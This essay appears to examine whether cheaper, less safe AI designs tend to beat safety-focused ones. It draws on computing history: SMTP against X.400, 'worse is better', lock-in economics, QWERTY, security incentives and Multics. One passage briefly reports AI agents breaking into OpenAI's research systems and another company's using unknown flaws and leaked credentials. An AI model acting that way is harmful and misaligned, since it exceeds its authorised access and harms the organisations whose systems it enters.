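# Do safer AI designs lose races to cheaper unsafe ones? The argument from computing history

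## What exactly is being claimed?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that an AI system built to strict safety requirements will lose to a cheaper one built without them. They expect a less careful rival to release its system while the careful builders are still checking theirs, and to be hard to displace by the time they finish. They often cite the history of computing, in which systems with weak security or loose engineering spread widely while sounder alternatives stayed rare.

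Email shows roughly what people mean when they say that the unsafe design won. Almost all email now travels by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a set of rules that the American researcher Jon Postel published in 1982. In 1984 the CCITT, an international committee of telephone administrations, published a rival set called X.400. It promised authenticated senders, encrypted message parts and labels for classified material, and governments in the United States and Europe wrote it into their purchasing rules, as Guay recounts in *Email could have been X.400 times better* (2026). SMTP had no built-in way to check who had sent a message. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), a later official text of the rules, calls such mail "inherently insecure" because even fairly casual users can connect to a mail server and create a message that seems to come from somebody else. By 1994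 X.400 linked about one million mailboxes, while an estimated 25 million people used the internet. X.400 survives in aviation, where it carries flight plans, and in a few military, government and banking systems.

### Better, compliant and safe

A safety-critical design is a system whose builders treat preventing serious harm as a requirement for deployment. A cheaper unsafe design is a rival system for the same use whose builders skip some of the safety work, so it costs less or is ready sooner. The two are in a race when each builder gains by being ready first, whether or not the builders think of themselves as racing. Time that one builder spends on safety then helps the other.

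A standards-compliant system conforms to a published technical specification. The International Organization for Standardization defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (quoted in Jakobs, *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?*). The definition doesn't require the document to describe a good or safe system, and the email case shows how much compliance, quality and safety can diverge.

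On paper, X.400 was better than internet email. A sender could recall a message, schedule it for later or ask for proof that somebody had read it, years before internet email offered anything similar. Its advantage in practice is much less clear. Crépin-Leblond (2025), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 69, Issue 11*, remembers X.400 as "unreliable", "unpredictable" and "flimsy", and so complex to set up that one small discrepancy could stop it working. Some of the promised features were also impossible for any software to guarantee. Nathaniel Borenstein, who designed how internet email carries attachments, pointed out to Guay that nobody could be sure of recalling a message once it had reached another company's server.

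Complying with a published standard did not help much either. X.400 had so many optional functions that two vendors could each follow it faithfully and still find that their products could not exchange mail. A mail server can follow SMTP fully and still accept a forged sender address.

X.400 had a real safety advantage, though a smaller one than its admirers suggest. The CCITT published its standards only once every four years, so in 1984 the committee published what it had rather than wait until 1988. Jakobs describes the security features in that first version as extremely sketchy. The later version had better security. Microsoft's *X.400 Transport Architecture*, part of the manual for a 2003 mail server, says that X.400 servers must authenticate themselves before they can transmit messages, which adds a layer of security. The same page warns that X.400 connections are harder to maintain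 than SMTP ones. The 1984 version of X.400 was more safety-minded than SMTP, but it was not strictly a safety-critical design, since the committee released it with the security unfinished.

### Arrival, lock-in and repair

The claim that cheaper unsafe designs win has three parts. The first, arrival, is that people deploy the unsafe design first. The second, lock-in, is that it then keeps its lead because each user would lose more by switching than they would gain from the better alternative. The third, repair, is that nobody makes the unsafe design safe before it does serious harm. People leave out this third part most often. Each part needs its own evidence, and one case can support one part while counting against another.

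Dates alone do not establish arrival, because one must also show that work on safety made the careful design late. The email dates fit, since SMTP came out two years before X.400, but the cause does not, because Jakobs does not list security among the reasons X.400 failed. He thinks X.400 largely defeated itself, and he blames several things: the four-year publishing cycle, incompatible early products, a failure to adapt to personal computers and office networks, the telephone monopolies' indifference to users, and a decision midway to turn a system for linking existing mail services into a complete replacement for them. He also doubts that there was much of a contest in the early years. In 1986 the American research network that used SMTP had only about 2,000 computers, while X.400 had the support of nearly all Western governments and many large suppliers.

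Showing lock-in requires evidence that users stay because leaving is hard, and not simply because they are content. Email is a much stronger case. A mail program is useless unless other people's programs understand it, so the installed base (all the copies already in use, with the habits and software built around them) makes it hard for anyone to switch. According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, hundreds of millions of mail programs and servers made any change to the rules slow and risky. A few servers had still not adopted a 1993 extension well over a decade later. But arriving first does not guarantee lock-in. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a head start over VHS and lost, though according to one economic study that Jakobs cites, Sony could have captured the market by using its head start to build an installed base through low prices.

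Engineers have repaired much of SMTP in forty years, but the servers already in use have limited how much of the repair they can make compulsory. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, list more than a dozen later additions that encrypt mail or help to verify its origin. Most modern mail servers now try to encrypt the connection when they pass a message on, so a substantial share of email travels encrypted between servers. But if encryption fails, the sending server usually sends the message unencrypted. Many servers still in wide use cannot encrypt or do not have encryption switched on, so the 2026 text still requires receiving servers to accept unencrypted mail.

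How much of the claim someone needs to defend depends on what they expect from AI. Someone who thinks the first serious failure of an advanced AI system would be beyond recovery needs to defend only arrival and a failure to repair the system in time. It would not matter whether users could have switched five years later. Someone who expects a long run of smaller accidents must also defend lock-in, because otherwise buyers and governments could react to the accidents by moving to something safer.

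### Who has drawn the comparison

In 2016 Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, told a US Senate subcommittee in written testimony (*Statement of Greg Brockman*) that the internet "was built with security as an afterthought, rather than a core principle." He gave the example of the retailer Target, which attackers had breached through insecure communication protocols, and urged AI developers to build in safety, security and ethics as early as possible. He also said that the United States must lead the development of AI. He did not discuss what should happen if these two aims conflict, which is the situation the argument about races addresses.

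Brockman's own website illustrated his point ten years later. In August 2026 he had an OpenAI system examine it, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. The system found thirteen problems in about fifteen minutes, including settings that did nothing to stop strangers from forging email in his name. It then spent roughly an hour on fixes, which included starting a phased introduction of email authentication. A remedy had existed for years and a well-informed person had not applied it, but applying it now took very little work.

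Others have repeated the comparison. SIGNAL Media's *Implementing Security by Design* reports that Michael Sikorski, chief technology officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made it before a congressional committee. It also quotes Lauren Zabierek, an adviser at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as saying that the market favours speed over security. CISA's position is that AI, like other software, should be secure by design. Wilson's *History Repeats* (2026) applies the comparison to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. His example is OpenClaw, an agent that spread very quickly and whose public store of add-ons contained 341 malicious ones.

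All of these are warnings, which make sense only if builders could choose otherwise. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* (2013), made the stronger prediction that AI development without a safety requirement would probably beat a provably safe design.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) gives the most developed argument from computer security. It argues that insecure computers are not mainly a research problem, because engineers have had the techniques for largely secure systems, with a few exceptions, since the 1960s and 1970s. Its example is capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or device only if it holds an unforgeable token for it, so an attacker who hijacks the program gains access to little else. According to the paper, such techniques would be adequate if society could rebuild computing on top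 of them from the beginning. But software and equipment worth trillions of dollars already rest on foundations that nobody can make secure, and few people will adopt a design that requires everyone to start again.

The authors argue that competition does not correct this because the world is not yet "hostile enough". A young software company has more urgent worries than attackers, so it copies the usual security practices and relies on larger firms to be more attractive targets. Once it is large enough to be a target itself, it has the money to manage its insecurity without removing the cause. The authors do not expect a disaster to change much either. They predict that after a major breach, institutions will put even more effort into the accepted practices that failed, because unfamiliar ones look too risky in an emergency.

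Peterson and colleagues also say that a security mechanism that costs 3% more than the insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread. They cite no study for this figure, so it is best read as a practitioners' rule of thumb. They also offer a counterexample, Ethereum, a network that runs programs on many computers at once so that no single operator can tamper with them. They estimate that it performs at least ten thousand times worse than a secure processor they had just dismissed as too expensive to catch on, yet people use it. They attribute this to the fact that victims of a flaw in such a system have no one to compensate them, so insecure systems fail early and visibly. If that is right, how much people will give up for safety depends on how soon they are hurt by its absence, and no fixed percentage will hold across technologies.

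The remedy they propose is a "genetic takeover", a term borrowed from biology. Builders grow the secure system inside the existing one, so it has to work with the old software and be worth using while that software still dominates. Once the new system is common enough, users start switching to it, and the old one eventually falls out of use. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way, after years of complementing them. Earthquake codes take a similar approach, letting unsafe buildings stand but requiring owners to reinforce them when they renovate. In 2017 they named half a dozen computing projects that were attempting something similar, and conceded that industry had not yet widely adopted any of them.

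This argument is about lock-in and repair. It barely covers how designs arrive in the first place, and it implies that the knowledge needed for the safer design was available early. Replacing an established design also takes time. Peterson and colleagues expected that software able to discover new security flaws on its own would appear before human-level AI, and that existing architectures would not survive it. Such software now exists, yet those architectures are still in use. The Next Web describes an incident in which AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and then another company's, using previously unknown flaws together with leaked passwords and keys. Brockman hopes that AI will also write secure software and prove it correct, which would make switching to the safer design much cheaper than Peterson and colleagues assumed.

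### Four questions for each case

A historical case is useful here only if it comes with answers to four questions.

1. What did safety cost? The answer should cover money, delay, lost performance and trouble for users, and it should separate the cost of safety from the cost of everything else in the careful design. A company that wanted early X.400 had to install a whole family of other protocols underneath it, an expense that had little to do with security.

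2. Why did the rival win? Skipped safety work is only one candidate. The internet's communication software was free, simple to install and part of the increasingly popular Unix operating system. Richard Gabriel's "worse is better", the thesis that simple, incomplete software spreads faster than complete and correct software, would predict SMTP's success even if X.400 had contained no security features at all.

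3. Was it repaired later? It matters how long the retrofit took (the safety work that people add after deployment), how much of the installed base it reached, and whether it came before or after the serious harm.

4. Who bore the harm meanwhile? Buyers who suffer from their own cheap choice have a reason to choose differently next time. That pressure is missing when the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who build or buy the product. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3, puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for 2025. In this kind of fraud a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier in order to redirect a payment. Some of the criminals use hijacked accounts, which a check on forged senders would not catch, so SMTP's design accounts for only part of the sum. Very few of the victims had any say in the choice of SMTP.

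## Why would a cheaper, less safe design win?

A builder who skips safety work saves time and money, but that alone does not explain why people would accept the result or keep it once something safer was on sale. The usual explanations come from a programmer's essay about the Unix operating system, economists' work on how technologies spread, and research into software sellers' incentives. Each depends on conditions that are not always met.

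### Worse is better

In the late 1980s Richard Gabriel ran a company that sold Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers. Business was poor, while the Unix operating system and C, the language designed for writing it, were spreading. Gabriel thought Lisp was better and wanted to know why it was losing. *The Rise of Worse is Better* contrasts two approaches to design. Gabriel calls one "the right thing", or the MIT approach, and the other "worse is better", or the New Jersey approach, after the state where Bell Labs wrote Unix. Designers of both kinds value the same four qualities but rank them differently.

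| Quality | The right thing | Worse is better |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Matters most in the interface, the part that users and other programmers deal with | Matters most in the implementation, the code inside, and comes before everything else |
| Correctness | Errors are unacceptable | Being simple is slightly better than being correct |
| Consistency | As important as correctness | Designers may give it up to keep the code simple |
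| Completeness | The design covers every case that people can reasonably expect | Designers must give it up whenever it would complicate the code |

Gabriel's example is what happens when something interrupts a program at an awkward moment.

1. A program asks the operating system to do something slow, such as reading a file. The request is a single instruction.
2. Before the system has finished, an interrupt arrives, perhaps because the user has pressed the keys that halt the program. The system must set the program aside in a state from which it can resume.
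3. Usually the system only needs to record which instruction the program had reached. That is not enough here, because the system is partway through a job of its own and is holding temporary data.
4. Under the MIT approach, the system undoes its partial work and returns the program to the instruction that made the request. When the program resumes, it makes the request again, and its author never has to think about the matter.
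5. Unix ends the request and sometimes returns an error code, which means that the request failed. The program's author has to check for the code and try again.

The MIT solution takes about a hundred pages of intricate code, while the Unix solution takes almost none because its designers passed the work to everyone who wrote programs for Unix. If those programmers forgot to check for an interruption, their programs could crash after one.

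Gabriel expects simpler software to spread faster. It takes less time to write and runs on weak machines, which matters because half of all computers are smaller or slower than the median. Programmers can also easily adapt it to new types of computers. Early Unix and C gave people perhaps 50% to 80% of what they wanted and ran almost anywhere, so Gabriel calls them "the ultimate computer viruses". Software designed as "the right thing" arrives late because the last 20% takes 80% of the effort, and then it runs well only on the most sophisticated hardware.

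Once the simpler system is widespread, its users get used to it and expect less. Its popularity also attracts people who want to improve it, and over time they bring it to about 90% of the right thing. Gabriel says that Lisp compilers, the programs that translate Lisp into machine instructions, were about as good as C compilers in 1987, but that many more experts wanted to improve the C compilers. He advises designers to release half of the right thing, let it spread and then improve it.

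Gabriel therefore predicts that the cheaper design will arrive first and keep its lead, but also that people will fix most of its flaws. The second prediction is more reassuring about features than about safety, because designs improve when users demand changes, and users who have learned to live without a protection may not demand it.

Richard Gabriel weighs simplicity against completeness, correctness and consistency. He mentions safety only in passing, when he says that programmers in the New Jersey tradition learn to sacrifice some of it for good performance. An incomplete program, such as a word processor without a spelling checker, is not necessarily dangerous. His argument applies to safety only where safety requires extra code, extra time or better hardware.

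Gabriel also sets two limits. The first version has to be "basically good", or it will not spread. And he warns readers not to conclude that C was the right vehicle for AI software, because in that case the half-solution was not basically right. He had in mind the hand-written AI programs of the 1980s, so the warning has little bearing on current systems. The first limit still matters, because if users consider preventing harm part of the basic job, a design that doesn't do so may fail Gabriel's test.

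Gabriel himself wrote the best-known rebuttal, *Worse is Better is Worse*, under the pen name Nickieben Bourbaki. He has never decided whether his thesis is right. In 2000 he wrote a paper against it for a conference panel, and a month or so later he wrote another in favour of it.

Bourbaki's main objection is that the two approaches never really competed. Unix spread from the PDP-11, a cheap small computer on which the main alternative was, in his view, far worse. The operating systems Gabriel admired ran on the PDP-10, a much more expensive machine. Even the VAX, which replaced the PDP-11, cost about a fifth as much. Customers bought the cheap computers and used the software that ran on them. If this is right, Unix succeeded more because of hardware prices than because of its design philosophy. Multics, an earlier operating system whose designers did make security a goal, is a closer test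 of whether safety loses.

Bourbaki also doubts that "the right thing" was better. A hundred pages of intricate code offer many chances for a serious mistake, while the simple version at least leaves the programmer with a problem that is easy to understand. By some accounts, complexity also made X.400 unreliable. Where safety comes from having less code, the simple design may be both quicker to build and safer to use.

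### How a small lead becomes permanent

Gabriel mostly explains how the simpler design gets ahead. Economists usually attribute a lasting lead to increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more valuable to each new user as more people adopt it. This can happen through network effects, or because its makers learn from experience and improve it.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and no rule sets which side of the road to drive on. At first drivers choose at random. Once one side is clearly ahead, everyone else joins it, and no driver can sensibly switch alone. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and the winning side need not be the better one.

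W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford University, turned this idea into a model of two competing technologies. He published the best-known version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, and must choose technology A or technology B at once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Each buyer compares the two payoffs, where

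payoff = natural value to this buyer + (gain per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters).

To illustrate the model, suppose buyers who prefer A value A at 10 and B at 7, while buyers who prefer B value B at 10 and A at 7. Each adoption of a technology adds 2 to its value for later buyers. Six buyers arrive, three of each type.

| Buyer | Naturally prefers | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Chooses | Total for A | Total for B |
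|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 9 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | B | 15 | 12 | A | 5 | 1 |

The fifth buyer prefers B but takes A, because A's lead of two adopters is worth 4 and the preference for B is worth only 3. Every later buyer will also choose A, because each new adoption widens its lead. But if the same six people arrive in a different order, with two who prefer B first, B gains a lead of two and all six choose B.

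With these numbers, the contest is over as soon as either technology is two adopters ahead. The first two adopters settle it half the time, and the first ten settle it about 97% of the time. A better technology is more likely to win, but it can still lose. If the people who prefer B value it at 12 instead of 10, A needs a lead of three to win while B still needs only two, yet A takes the whole market 40% of the time.

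The model also shows why the timing of an intervention matters. In the table, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would have persuaded the fifth buyer to choose B and reopened the contest. A seventh buyer of the same type would need more than 5, and the figure rises with every sale. Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies have little effect once a market has locked in.

In the symmetrical version of the model, chance would favour the safer technology half the time, so the claim that unsafe designs tend to win needs a systematic reason for them to get ahead. Delay could be one. Suppose that B is the safer design, valued at 12 by those who prefer it, and that its builders are still testing when the first three buyers arrive. All three must take A, and B never finds a customer. If the same people valued B at 50, A would need a lead of 22 buyers to shut B out. The outcome depends on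 how long the safety work takes and how much buyers care about the result.

Arthur describes several situations in which lock-in does not occur. If a technology becomes more expensive as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, the market tends to divide. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of wider use level off, or if users have different enough needs. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because the less efficient one could handle a wider range of cotton.

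The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that lock-in to a worse product is much rarer than Arthur implies. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they first separate choices that people later regret from choices that they could have known were wrong. They count only the avoidable mistakes against markets. They then examine a second example of Arthur's, in which the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, B is better once more than thirty people have adopted it. But buyers who look only at today's payoff will choose A, and so will everybody after them.

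Liebowitz and Margolis reply that someone who knows these figures can profit from them. Buyers who can see that the market will be large will know that B will serve them better. If somebody owns B, through a patent for example, the owner can pay the first customers to join and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 expected adopters, the owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and the owner of B up to 2,090, so the owner of the better technology could outbid its rival.

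Arthur answers that expectations can also make lock-in worse, because people may choose a technology just because they expect it to win. Subsidies from a technology's owner also have a limit where safety is concerned. An owner who subsidises early customers has to earn the money back from later ones, who will pay only for benefits they value. If the safer design mainly protects people other than its customers, its owner may never recover the subsidy.

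Liebowitz and Margolis do have a good real example in Betamax, which reached the American market nearly two years before VHS. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers were not yet locked in and could easily see the advantage of VHS.

### The typewriter keyboard

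These economists disagreed mainly about QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the layout to show how an inferior standard could survive for a century.

In David's account, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the typewriter's keys because the metal bars carrying the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The arms manufacturer Remington bought the rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, so the layout was far from secure. Other inventors soon built typewriters without the jamming bars. Some used the more sensible Ideal keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

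David thinks QWERTY won because of touch typing. The first touch typists, in the late 1880s, learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

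In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a keyboard layout that he said was faster and easier to learn. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly showed that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. He explains that private employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. He concludes that competition led the industry to standardise on "the wrong system", but warns that one story cannot show how much of the world works this way.

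Five years later, Liebowitz and Margolis reported finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior (*The Fable of the Keys*, 1990). They explain the problems with the Navy study in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for *Reason* magazine. They had great difficulty finding a copy of the study and suspect that few people who cited it had read it. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. A group of 18 given further training on QWERTY improved by 28%, from 29 words a minute.

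The comparison was unfair. For the Dvorak group, the researchers compared each typist's first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the measured starting speed and lowered the final one. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also omits how the Navy chose the QWERTY typists. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on this kind of study. Another researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment.

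Later tests were less favourable to him. The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, announced a trial in January 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). QWERTY proved at least as efficient as Dvorak in the trial, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Dvorak did better in three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, but only by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%.

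David has accused the two critics of mischaracterising the facts, but their case on the quality of the keyboards seems stronger than his. Most trained typists would not bother to switch keyboards for an advantage of a few per cent. QWERTY may still be an example of lock-in, but if the advantage is that small, society loses little, and the case is weak evidence that markets hold on to much worse products. It is even weaker evidence for an argument about safety, because neither keyboard endangered anyone.

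### Why software companies ship first and fix later

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecure computers result from bad incentives at least as much as from technical difficulty.

Three features of software markets encourage companies to hurry. A product is worth more to each user when others have it, which economists call a network effect. The first copy may cost millions to produce, while further copies cost almost nothing. And customers find it expensive to switch. Together these features tend to produce one dominant firm, so a company gains a great deal by entering early. Anderson thinks this explains the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He calls it rational in many such markets, though cynics sometimes blamed it on a moral failing of Bill Gates, a co-founder of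 Microsoft. He acknowledges that economists disagree about network effects, and he does not measure how often first movers win.

Besides saving time, leaving out security can help a company attract developers. A new operating system needs developers to write applications for it, because customers buy the system that has the most software, and compulsory security makes the developers' work harder. Anderson therefore thinks that strong security would have reduced the value of Windows while Microsoft was competing for developers. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with full administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. On Anderson's view, a company may leave security out even when adding it would cause no delay.

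Getting it right by version 3 is also harder for security than for features. Users are satisfied once the functions they need work, but an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. Anderson imagines a large product with a million bugs, of which the defenders find 100,000 in a year while an attacker finds one. The chance that the defenders have found the attacker's bug is 10%. So the improvement Gabriel predicts, from half of the right thing to 90% of it, could satisfy nearly every user and still leave the system easy to break into.

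Anderson suggested some solutions. If many flaws have a common cause, one change may remove them all. For example, a new compiler might remove a whole class of memory errors. Designers can also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. He doubted that companies would do this soon, because it would again make application developers' work harder.

### When buyers cannot see the difference

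None of this would matter much if customers insisted on secure products and paid more for them, but they often cannot tell which products are secure. Anderson borrows an explanation from the economist George Akerlof, who described a market for used cars. In Akerlof's example, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which.

Suppose buyers would pay $3,000 for a good car and $1,000 for a bad one, but can't tell which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will accept that, so only the bad cars remain for sale. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security has trouble charging for it if a careless rival can make the same promises.

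Independent testing can solve this if the tester works for the people who rely on the result. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to use itself. Under the Common Criteria, a later international scheme, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Vendors therefore have a reason to look for whoever will ask the fewest questions, and Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all the half-dozen or so disputed cases he was involved in.

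### When somebody else suffers the harm

Even a buyer who can judge security perfectly may not pay for it if the harm falls on others. Anderson takes an example from the economist Hal Varian. In 2000, attackers took control of many poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. A computer owner might spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* compares this to air pollution, because people who connect insecure computers to the internet, like people who burn coal, do not pay the full cost of what they do.

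Varian proposed making network operators pay for the damage done by the hostile traffic they carried. The operators could then supply protection themselves or press their customers to install it. The history of cash machines suggests that this can work. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and changed only after epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security than the European banks, but they spent the money more effectively.

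Anderson's comparison of banks in different countries is some of the most useful evidence in his paper, because the banks were in the same business and the main difference he points to was who bore the loss. The comparison cannot rule out every other cause, but it suggests that the less secure system wins only under some liability rules, and that a secure one need not be more expensive.

In a very close contest, a company may knowingly cut safety even if it would bear all of the risk itself, because it considers losing worse. Externalities make the problem more severe, since the company then gains from the risk without bearing all of it.

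### Do people pay for safety in cars?

However, people do pay for safety when they can see it and it protects them or their families. Manufacturers of cars and baby products advertise it, and Volvo built much of its reputation on it. In such markets, competition can make products safer because a company that neglects safety may lose customers.

The history of cars supports this only in part. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, about 2% of its buyers took them. The belts were visible, fairly cheap and protected the person paying, so neither hidden quality nor an externality explains the poor sales. Most customers apparently did not want much protection against an accident they thought unlikely, and competition gave them what they wanted. Many Americans went on driving without belts for years after new cars had to include them.

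*Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay on the history of regulation, argues that car buyers look mostly at price, fuel economy and styling, that they rarely seek out crash-test ratings, and that regulation made cars safer. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Engineers had shown in the 1950s that airbags could work, but the country did not require them in all new passenger cars until 1998. The essay goes too far when it says that every study has refuted the idea that consumers choose safety, and it does not identify the studies. But the delays are hard to reconcile with strong demand for safety from buyers. According to the essay, manufacturers found after the rules took effect that compliance cost less than they had predicted and that safety features helped to sell cars.

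## Did secure computers lose to insecure ones?

Engineers have several times built computers with security as a central aim, only for customers to buy cheaper, less secure ones. Three cases are documented well enough to examine using the four questions: the Multics operating system, a US government programme that graded computers by how well they protected secrets, and an Intel processor that checked access to data in hardware. The secure design lost in the market each time, but it is much less clear that security was the reason.

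### Multics and Unix

MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began designing Multics in 1965. They wanted a "computer utility", one large machine that would serve many customers, much as a power station does. Those customers might be competitors, so the system had to protect them from each other. Each file had a list of the people who could use it. The hardware also enforced "rings" of privilege. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, and ordinary programs ran further out, where they could not tamper with the core.

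Karger and Schell (2002) point out in *Thirty Years Later* that Multics suffered very few buffer overflows, by then one of the most common ways to break into a computer. An attacker sends a program more text than it has room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can use this to make the computer run their own instructions. Four features of Multics made this difficult.

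1. Its programmers mostly used PL/I, a language in which every piece of text has a maximum length, and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. In C, the language of Unix, a program finds the end of a text by looking for a zero byte, so a careless copy can run past the available space.
2. The hardware divided memory into segments. A program that ran off the end of one segment caused an error instead of reaching the next.
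3. The stack, where a program records which procedure to return to, grew upwards, so excess text spilled into unused space. On most other machines it could overwrite the return address, which is what the attacker wants to change.
4. The hardware refused to run anything marked as data, which made planted instructions useless.

Multics was still far from fully secure. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted programmers with Secret clearance to share a Pentagon computer with analysts who used Top Secret data. Honeywell, which had bought General Electric's computer business, thought Multics was secure enough and at first declined to improve it. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show that it wasn't. Both had worked on Multics as students at MIT, but they attacked MIT's system without using a privileged account.

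Karger and Schell broke into Multics. They also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in a development system at MIT, and confirmed that Honeywell then delivered it to the Pentagon. It was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Multicians, a website run by former Multics developers, states that nobody ever discovered a back door in this model of Multics, which is hard to reconcile with Karger and Schell's account.

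The two officers concluded that Multics was significantly better than other contemporary systems but not certifiably secure. The Air Force could use it where everyone had at least a Secret clearance, but not where some users had none. The officers recommended rebuilding it around a security kernel, a core that checks every access to data and is small enough for people to verify completely. Van Vleck writes in *B2 Security Evaluation* that early prototypes suggested this would halve the code in ring 0, which was about 44,000 lines in 1974, but would also slow the system noticeably. The developers did not have the resources to fix the slowdown. The Air Force stopped its computer security work in 1976. Lipner (2015) writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving.

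The evidence for Multics's good security record is also limited. One reader of a blog post by the security writer Schneier (2007) objected that the sample was small. Only 82 sites ever ran Multics, according to MIT's *GE-645 Multics System, Artist's Rendition*, so attackers had far less reason to study it than they later did to study Unix.

#### Why Unix spread

Multics lost to Unix even though it reached users first. MIT opened it to them in late 1969, when Unix was barely under way. Bell Labs had left the Multics project earlier that year because it saw no prospect of a working system soon, and some of its programmers went on to write Unix, which was much smaller. The delay therefore helped to create Multics's rival. But it is weak evidence of how much security slows a project, because security was only one of dozens of new things the designers were attempting. They were also building a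 hierarchical file system, linking programs while they ran and letting several processors share the work.

Hardware explains much more, as Gabriel argued under the name Bourbaki. MIT's first Multics computer had two processors, each running about 435,000 instructions a second, and about three megabytes of memory. In spring 1970 it could serve 35 people at once. A later installation at General Motors used up to six processors to serve 200. A university department that could afford only a PDP-11 could run Unix but not Multics, even a less secure version of it. An antitrust settlement also kept AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, out of the computer business, so AT&T licensed Unix to universities cheaply, with the source code.

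Even customers who could afford a mainframe often chose a less secure one. In October 1971 General Electric's former computer business, by then part of Honeywell, won a $46 million order for 35 mainframes, about $1.3 million each, for the US military's worldwide command system. They ran a version of GCOS, an ordinary operating system that testers repeatedly broke into. But the Pentagon data centre that wanted to mix Secret and Top Secret work eventually installed six Multics machines. Multics received its official security rating only in 1985, and Multicians' *Multics timeline 1965-2014* dates its cancellation to the same year.

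Multics would probably have lost to Unix even without its security features. But Karger and Schell say that developers of small computers wrongly decided that these machines needed less protection. That decision looks more reasonable for a laboratory computer in 1975, with a few users who knew each other, than for the same software on the internet. The mistake was leaving the protections out for so long after circumstances had changed.

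Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that many operating systems had only recently begun to stop the processor from running data as instructions, which Multics had done about thirty years earlier. They gave four possible reasons why people accepted weaker systems: the systems were safer than they seemed, attackers were less capable or motivated, the information was less valuable, or people could not or would not recognise the need for something better. They clearly favoured the last. The second and third seem enough to explain the choice of the first Unix users, who had few attackers and little worth stealing. Much of the harm fell on people who connected to networks years later.

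### The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel

The US government's grading programme is a better test, because the main customer said it wanted security and suffered without it. In 1972 an expert panel estimated that the lack of computers able to keep different levels of classified material apart was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. The Air Force had to run separate machines for each level, clear every user to the highest level, or wipe a machine before switching levels.

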